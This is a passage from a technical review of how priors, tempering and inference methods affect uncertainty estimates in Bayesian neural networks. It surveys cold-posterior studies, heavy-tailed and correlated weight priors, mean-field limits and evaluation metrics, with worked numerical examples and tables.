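Both versions also start from the same trained network, so the comparison can't measure the benefit of averaging over different features. Ober and colleagues tested for that benefit by sampling all the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. On the task of predicting people's ages from photographs, sampling reduced the test error from 0.40 to 0.16 for both the ordinary network and the one with a Gaussian process output. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed the test log-likelihood of the Gaussian process version (−1.11, against −1.13 for the pretrained version in the earlier table). Uncertainty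 about the features therefore seems to matter much more on some problems than on others.

The choice of inference method matters even when the features are fixed. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) puts a small Bayesian network with 64 ReLU units on top of a pretrained one and computes its predictive distribution without sampling. On CIFAR-100 its calibration error was 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the next best method. The other methods included a last-layer Laplace approximation. One reason that approximation can fall short, according to *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), is that its uncertainty can only be as good as the trained weights it is centred on.

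## Testing whether the prior improved the uncertainty

A trained network's uncertainty depends on its prior, but also on the likelihood, the inference method and the test inputs. Good results after training are therefore weak evidence for a prior unless the comparison changes the prior and nothing else. A useful comparison takes three steps:

1. Draw functions from each prior and inspect them before using any data.
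2. On a small version of the problem, compute the posterior accurately, with an exact Gaussian process or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and see whether the cheaper method meant for the full problem agrees.
3. Score the predictions in several ways, on ordinary test points, on points in a gap in the training data and on unfamiliar inputs.

### Drawing functions from the prior

For a classifier, one can look at the class probabilities that each sampled network gives to real images. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this for a 20-layer residual network with standard Gaussian weights. Each sampled network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every CIFAR-10 image. The average over 100 sampled networks was close to uniform, so the fault was visible only in individual draws, as it was when Tran and colleagues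 tested LeNet5.

Enough data can overrule a prior that fails this check, and the remaining steps show whether it does.

### Separating the prior from the inference

Testing each prior with an accurate inference method and a faster approximate one gives four results to compare. If the priors differ under accurate inference but not under the approximation, the approximation has removed the prior's effect. If they differ only under the approximation, the gain may not carry over to other methods. For accurate inference, an exact Gaussian process gives the posterior of an infinitely wide network, and HMC samples from the posterior of the finite network.

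One can also test the inference alone by generating data from the model's own prior. The exact posterior then gives the best predictions on average, so if altering the computed posterior improves them, the inference is inaccurate. Wenzel and colleagues ran this test on networks with one to three layers of ten ReLU units. Their sampler skips the step that corrects HMC's numerical errors. It agreed closely with HMC when it used all the data at every step, and no alteration improved the predictions of either method. Their 20-layer network was too large for this comparison and needed small batches of data, so they checked the sampler indirectly.

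### What each score misses

The negative log predictive density (NLPD) is the average of −log p(y | x, D) over the test points. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and variance v, each point contributes

½ log(2πv) + (y − m)²/2v

Interval coverage is the share of test points that fall inside the model's 95% intervals and should be about 95%. The table gives both scores for four models whose errors are Gaussian.

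| Typical error | Predicted standard deviation | NLPD | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.74 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 81% |

The last model has the best NLPD because it is more accurate, although its intervals miss about a fifth of the observations. A prior can therefore lower the NLPD by improving only the fit, so it helps to report the mean error as well.

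Both scores also depend on the total variance, including noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the correct epistemic variance is 0.1. Estimating the epistemic variance as 0.01 instead raises the NLPD by only 0.002. Two priors can therefore differ tenfold in epistemic variance and score almost the same on noisy data.

Coverage is an average over the test set. If 95% of the test points lie near the training data and 5% lie in a gap, coverage of 98% near the data and 38% in the gap averages to 95%. Coverage also doesn't measure the width of the intervals. A model that predicts the range containing 95% of the training outputs for every input passes a coverage check. With 50 test points, the standard error of the coverage is 3 percentage points.

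Calibration error, the usual score for classifiers, has a similar weakness. A classifier that predicts the class frequencies of the training data for every input is well calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between inputs.

The score for detecting unfamiliar inputs uses only the ranking of the predicted variances. Multiplying every variance by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show whether the error bars are the right size. The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose.

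Some researchers report the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its errors. This correlation is low even when the error bars are exactly right, because errors are random. For example, if the correct standard deviation is 1 at half the points and 3 at the other half, the correlation is 0.51.

### Cold posteriors

The most discussed evidence against standard weight priors comes from tempering. Wenzel and colleagues raise the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and call the result a cold posterior when T is below 1. This counts every observation 1/T times and raises the prior to the power 1/T, which multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. Other researchers temper only the likelihood.

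The difference matters for uncertainty. Suppose an unknown number has a standard Gaussian prior, and four observations with noise variance 1 average 0.8.

| Method | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Tempered likelihood only, T = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.024 |

For a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, a cold posterior at temperature T multiplies the whole posterior covariance by T. Under an RBF prior, the variance far from the data then approaches Ts² instead of the prior variance s². A cold posterior can therefore score better on inputs near the data while removing most of the uncertainty that the prior was meant to provide elsewhere. Tempering only the likelihood keeps the full prior variance far from the data.

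In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues tested two models, the 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. The image model improved markedly once T fell below 0.1 and was still better than the single network at T = 0.0001. The text model did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

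They then looked for the cause. Changing the batch size or the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove the effect, and in fully connected networks it grew with width and depth. They concluded that the prior was partly responsible but might not be the only cause.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the same two models. At T = 1, the Bayesian networks predicted better than both a single network and an ensemble of 50. The researchers used Wenzel and colleagues' code to trace the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

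Augmentation makes the likelihood ambiguous because it is unclear how many independent observations the altered copies of one image should count as. For this reason, some earlier work counted each image five times, which is the same as setting T to 1/5 in the likelihood. But augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used none. The remaining explanations are the sampler or some other difference between the two set-ups.

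Wilson and Izmailov also argued in 2020 that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, but Wenzel and colleagues dispute this. More recently, Odgers and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler model, Bayesian linear regression. They argue that a cold posterior can correct a misestimated predictive variance without changing the mean, while tempering only the likelihood changes both the mean and the variance. Their result applies to approximate posteriors, so better scores at low temperature may reflect a fault in the inference rather than in the prior.

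### Heavy-tailed and correlated weight priors

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues compared weight priors directly in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021). To find candidate priors, they trained networks without a prior and examined the final weights. The weights in fully connected networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, over an image, and neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated.

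They based their priors on these observations. The heavy-tailed priors were Laplace and Student-t distributions. The correlated prior was a Gaussian in which two weights in the same 3 × 3 filter have correlation exp(−d), where d is their distance in pixels. Adjacent weights therefore have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06.

Correlations between weights also affect the infinite-width kernel. With independent weights, a convolutional network with infinitely many filters can lose the benefit of using the same filter at every location. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk showed in 2021 that correlated weights restore it.

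For each prior, network and temperature, Fortuin and colleagues ran five chains of a stochastic-gradient sampler for 2,700 passes through the data. The table summarises their 2021 results.

| Network and data | Best prior for error and NLPD | Calibration and detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Heavy-tailed, except Student-t at low temperatures | Heavy tails worsened calibration and barely changed detection |
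| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | Heavy tails improved calibration and worsened detection |
| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Gaussian, slightly better with correlations | Heavy tails helped only calibration on FashionMNIST |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian, mainly at low temperatures | Correlations helped considerably at low temperatures |

Better predictions didn't reliably come with better uncertainty estimates. In the fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors also removed the cold posterior effect, which suggests that the Gaussian prior caused it there. In the residual network, the better prior made the effect stronger, but switching off data augmentation almost eliminated it, which agrees with the HMC study. On standard regression datasets, heavy-tailed priors helped little or not at all.

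The effect of heavy-tailed weights on the function prior is not obvious. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) shows that heavier-tailed weight priors make the priors over hidden units' values heavier-tailed still. With Gaussian weights, these values also become more heavy-tailed with every layer, but the effect is milder. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that tempered posteriors under heavy-tailed priors can approach the true function at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Neither result shows that the error bars are right on a particular dataset. The networks in the 2021 experiments had only 100 units per layer, and part of their gain may disappear in very wide networks, where the shape of the output weights' distribution no longer matters if its variance is finite.

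### Accurate inference under input shift

An accurate posterior can predict badly when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that Bayesian networks sampled with HMC could be less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary networks.

Their explanation starts with the pixels near the border of an MNIST image, which are black in nearly every training example. The weights attached to these pixels have no effect on the training outputs, so their posterior is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a Gaussian prior penalises large weights, so it shrinks these weights to zero.

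Suppose 300 pixels are always black in training, and the test images have noise with standard deviation 0.3 in those pixels. With a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, the noise adds a random number with variance 300 × 0.3² = 27 to the weighted sum in each hidden unit. This number differs between posterior samples. A network with zero weights on these pixels ignores the noise. The same problem arises for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant in the training data.

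The proposed remedy is a different prior that gives the first layer's weights a covariance proportional to that of the training inputs, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The weights then have almost no variance in directions where the training inputs never vary, so noise along those directions has little effect on the network's output.

This prior also makes the network less able to detect anything unusual in those pixels. As in the toy problem of feature collapse, the modeller has to decide whether an input that differs only in an unused direction is unfamiliar. Ignoring that direction helps on a test of accuracy under noise but may hurt on a detection test.

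Tempering can also help because a cold posterior shrinks the weights that the data leave undetermined. With T = 0.1, the extra variance in the example drops from 27 to 2.7. This may be why Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that tempering might help under distribution shift, although it was unnecessary on ordinary test data.

The noise moves an image by a distance of about 5.2 (√27). Under an RBF kernel on the raw pixels, the noisy image and the original are almost uncorrelated when the length scale ℓ is 1, but have a correlation of 0.87 when ℓ = 9.7.

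In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors in the Infinite-Width Limit*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared Gaussian processes that use the kernels of infinitely wide networks with finite networks. In one version, they treated class labels as regression targets so that they could compute the posterior exactly, then converted the outputs into class probabilities. These models were well calibrated under distribution shift. Placing an infinitely wide layer on top of pretrained features also gave better calibration than a finite layer.

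These results weaken the idea that the priors of ordinary architectures always cause overconfidence. But the finite networks used for comparison differ in inference method and ability to learn features as well as in width. The conversion to class probabilities can also affect calibration on its own.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Suppose a model has observations at x = −2 and x = 2, each with noise variance 0.01. Under an RBF prior with variance 1 and length scale 1, the exact posterior standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.98, almost the prior value of 1, but a common approximation can remove this uncertainty.

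The approximation is mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight an independent Gaussian. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved that this limits the variance of ReLU networks with one hidden layer between two inputs that lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. In the example, the variance at each observation is about 0.0099, so the standard deviation at zero can be at most √0.0198 ≈ 0.14.

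A posterior can be certain at both clusters and uncertain between them only if changes in different weights cancel at the clusters and add up elsewhere. They can't cancel this way if the weights are independent. Monte Carlo dropout has a similar limit in these networks if it doesn't drop inputs. Its variance is a convex function of the input, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

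Foong and colleagues also proved that mean-field approximations to deeper networks can, in principle, represent uncertainty between clusters of data, but in their experiments the trained approximations still underestimated it.

The prior can also make a model confident where its predictions are wrong. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew a function from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and observed it in three narrow clusters of 50 points. An ensemble of ordinary networks and the group's model with random ReLU functions were both confident but wrong between the clusters. The group's model with random cosines, which approximates an RBF prior, stayed uncertain there. The sampled ReLU functions were nearly straight lines over the interval, and two clusters are enough to determine a straight line.

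| Model | Detecting badly predicted points | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Random ReLU functions | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Random cosines, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.681 |
| Random cosines, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.596 |

The ReLU and cosine models have almost equal detection scores, although their error bars look very different in the plots. The detection score depends only on how the points rank by uncertainty, so the ReLU model could nearly match the cosine model by being only slightly more uncertain between the clusters than at them. The correlation between uncertainty and error shows the difference between the models much more clearly.

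The true function came from an RBF process, which favours the cosine model. On the eight real datasets described earlier, the order was reversed, and the ordinary ensemble had the highest correlation on five.

Two details of the experiment qualify that reversal. The true function is unknown for real data, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured errors against a network trained on the full dataset. Errors that this network shares with the ensemble would go unnoticed. In addition, the models with random functions learn their uncertainty without using the training outputs, so it can't reflect where the function is hard to fit. The correlations were close to zero for all models on the power-plant dataset.

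### Wide networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping too much of the prior. Sun and colleagues had already seen predictions get worse as networks grew. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) analyses the problem for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. The infinite-width posterior of such a network matches that of Bayesian linear regression, so the correct predictions are known.

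The KL divergence in the variational objective adds up over all the weights, so in a wide network it can outweigh a fixed amount of data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that above a certain width, the best mean-field approximation has a mean of zero for every weight. For inputs with average squared value 1 and no correlation between them, this happens when the number of hidden units exceeds

(n/σ²)² ‖R‖² / d

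where n is the number of observations, σ² the noise variance, R the list of least-squares slopes and d the number of inputs. With one input, 100 observations, noise variance 1 and a slope of 0.5, the threshold is 2,500 units.

| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 |
| Exact posterior, infinite width | 0.495 | 0.0099 |
| Mean-field approximation, 10,000 units | 0 | 0.98 |

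After 100 observations, the mean-field network's predictions are almost identical to the prior's. Its error bars are wide because it has learned almost nothing from the data, but someone who saw only the error bars might think the prior had improved the uncertainty estimates.

The usual fix is to temper the likelihood. Zhang and Randrianarisoa study how fast the temperature T must fall as the number of hidden units M grows. They find that T proportional to 1/√M can recover the exact posterior mean and T proportional to 1/M can recover the exact variance, but no schedule of this kind recovers both. With T proportional to 1/M, the mean becomes the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. In the example, which has 100 observations, the mean is 0.5 instead of the exact 0.495. With two observations, it would be 0.5 instead of 0.33.

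Published variational methods have multiplied the KL term by factors between 0.00001 and 0.5. The factor changes how strongly the prior influences the result, so two studies of the same prior may not be comparable if they use different factors. The theory covers only linear networks, but Coker and colleagues (2022) proved the underlying collapse for networks with tanh and similar activations.

### Small training sets

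In Raina and Schmah's October 2025 study of small training sets, the advantage of Bayesian networks varied greatly. The table gives the average detection score over four sets of unfamiliar images. Entropy measures how evenly the predicted probability is spread over the classes, and mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree.

| Detection method | MNIST, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
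|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Entropy, Bayesian network | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Largest logit, ordinary network | 0.504 | 0.907 |
| Largest average logit, Bayesian network | 0.935 | 0.926 |

On MNIST, the Bayesian network was far better at detection. It was also more accurate, at 95.2% against 88.3%, so some of the gain may come from a better classifier. With only 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy gave a score of 0.145 on characters from other alphabets. This is far below chance, so the network was usually more confident on those characters than on digits.

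On CIFAR-10, the gain was small, and mutual information did much worse than plain entropy. Raina and Schmah blame the prior. Their MNIST network used a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, while their CIFAR-10 network used a single Gaussian for each weight, based on weights pretrained on another image dataset.

But the dataset, the architecture and the use of pretraining also changed between the two experiments. In the MNIST experiment they also gave the KL term a tenth of its normal weight. Their results show that Bayesian networks can detect unfamiliar images well with little data, but not which part of the method was responsible. Training the same network on the same images under both priors would show how much the prior contributed.

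### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation gives a more practical test, because the optimiser uses the uncertainty to choose what to evaluate next. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared Bayesian networks with standard Gaussian processes as models of the unknown function. The ranking depended strongly on the problem. Among inference methods for networks with a distribution over all their weights, HMC did best and ensembles did relatively poorly. Infinitely wide networks were particularly promising for functions with many input variables.

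The last result fits the later finding by Doumont and colleagues that linear kernels work well in high dimensions, since wide ReLU networks also favour nearly linear functions. It does not show that the networks' error bars were accurate. Papenmeier and colleagues found that an optimiser can do well by searching near the best points so far, regardless of its model's quality.

Choosing a batch of points at once tests the correlations between a model's predictions, which ordinary scores miss. Suppose two models both predict a standard Gaussian at each of two inputs, but one treats the two values as independent and the other gives them a correlation of 0.9. Both models have the same NLPD at each point, but their joint NLPDs for the pair differ.

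| Observed values | Joint NLPD, independent | Joint NLPD, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 2.66 | 1.53 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 2.66 | 9.11 |

A model with the right correlations can avoid filling a batch with candidates that are likely to fail together. Because a kernel specifies correlations, the joint score tests it more directly.

Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) showed the difference in experiments in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*. Like Diaz-Bone and colleagues, they add a fixed function to a trainable network, but they first train that function to reproduce samples from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, passed through a function that bounds its values. On test functions from the same process with up to 64 inputs, all the versions had similar scores for single points. The pretrained prior had the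 best joint score, and a prior from random Fourier features also beat a random linear one.

They then searched a pool of 46,000 molecules for those that bind most strongly to EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. With the pretrained prior, the search matched the best molecule found by a greedy baseline in a fifth as many rounds as the baseline took. About 13,000 of the molecules had real measurements. The rest were computer-generated, and their labels came from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, so the benchmark favoured a prior pretrained on similar functions. They also report finding potent candidates in up to ten times fewer rounds in a second search, of the company's own library of real molecules.

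### Exploration in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can use epistemic uncertainty to seek out unfamiliar situations. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the training method can undo the benefit of a good prior for this kind of exploration.

The agent learns a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state. The training target for each state includes the network's prediction for the next state, which includes the fixed random function's value there. The difference between the random function's values at successive states acts like noise in the reward. A shorter length scale makes the random function vary faster, which increases this noise.

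Their remedy uses separate networks to predict the reward, cancel the random function at visited states and pass the remaining uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. They tested it on a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole. With the usual training, the uncertainty was almost the same in familiar and unfamiliar states. With the separate networks, it was low in states the agent visited often and higher elsewhere. On a simulated running robot, the remedy improved the uncertainty only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

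The full method explored more than every competitor in a maze and with the running robot, and matched the best one on a 50 × 50 grid. Replacing the RBF prior hurt most on the robot and made little difference on the grid, where every cell has its own input and almost any random function can signal novelty. In the maze, periodically resetting part of the networks towards random weights mattered most. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose the length scale for each environment by how well the agent explored, which favours their method.

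### When the tests disagree

In most tests that place points in a gap or far from the data, models with the RBF prior stayed uncertain where those with ReLU priors did not. This was true in D'Angelo and Henning's two-dimensional plots, in the experiment with three clusters, and in most of the real datasets with a gap. The differences are usually much smaller on inputs similar to the training data, as in Meronen and colleagues' benchmarks, partly because noise is much larger than the epistemic variance.

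The ranking of methods also depends on what the uncertainty is used for. *probly*, the 2026 software paper, compares many uncertainty methods on three tasks. In the first, the model may decline to answer when it is uncertain, and is scored on its accuracy on the remaining questions. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at this on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, but several methods, including ensembles, clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar images.

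The third task was active learning. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that selected for labeling the examples whose two most probable classes had the closest probabilities. Most methods did no better than random selection. Total uncertainty, which includes label noise, was a better guide than epistemic uncertainty alone, possibly because label noise is high near the boundary between two classes, where an extra label is informative.

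On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than the ordinary network. The ensemble matched the ordinary network's best strategy even when it picked its examples at random, so most of its advantage came from being a more accurate classifier. The same control is useful for testing priors, since comparing each model's uncertainty-guided choices with its own random choices separates the value of its uncertainty from its accuracy.
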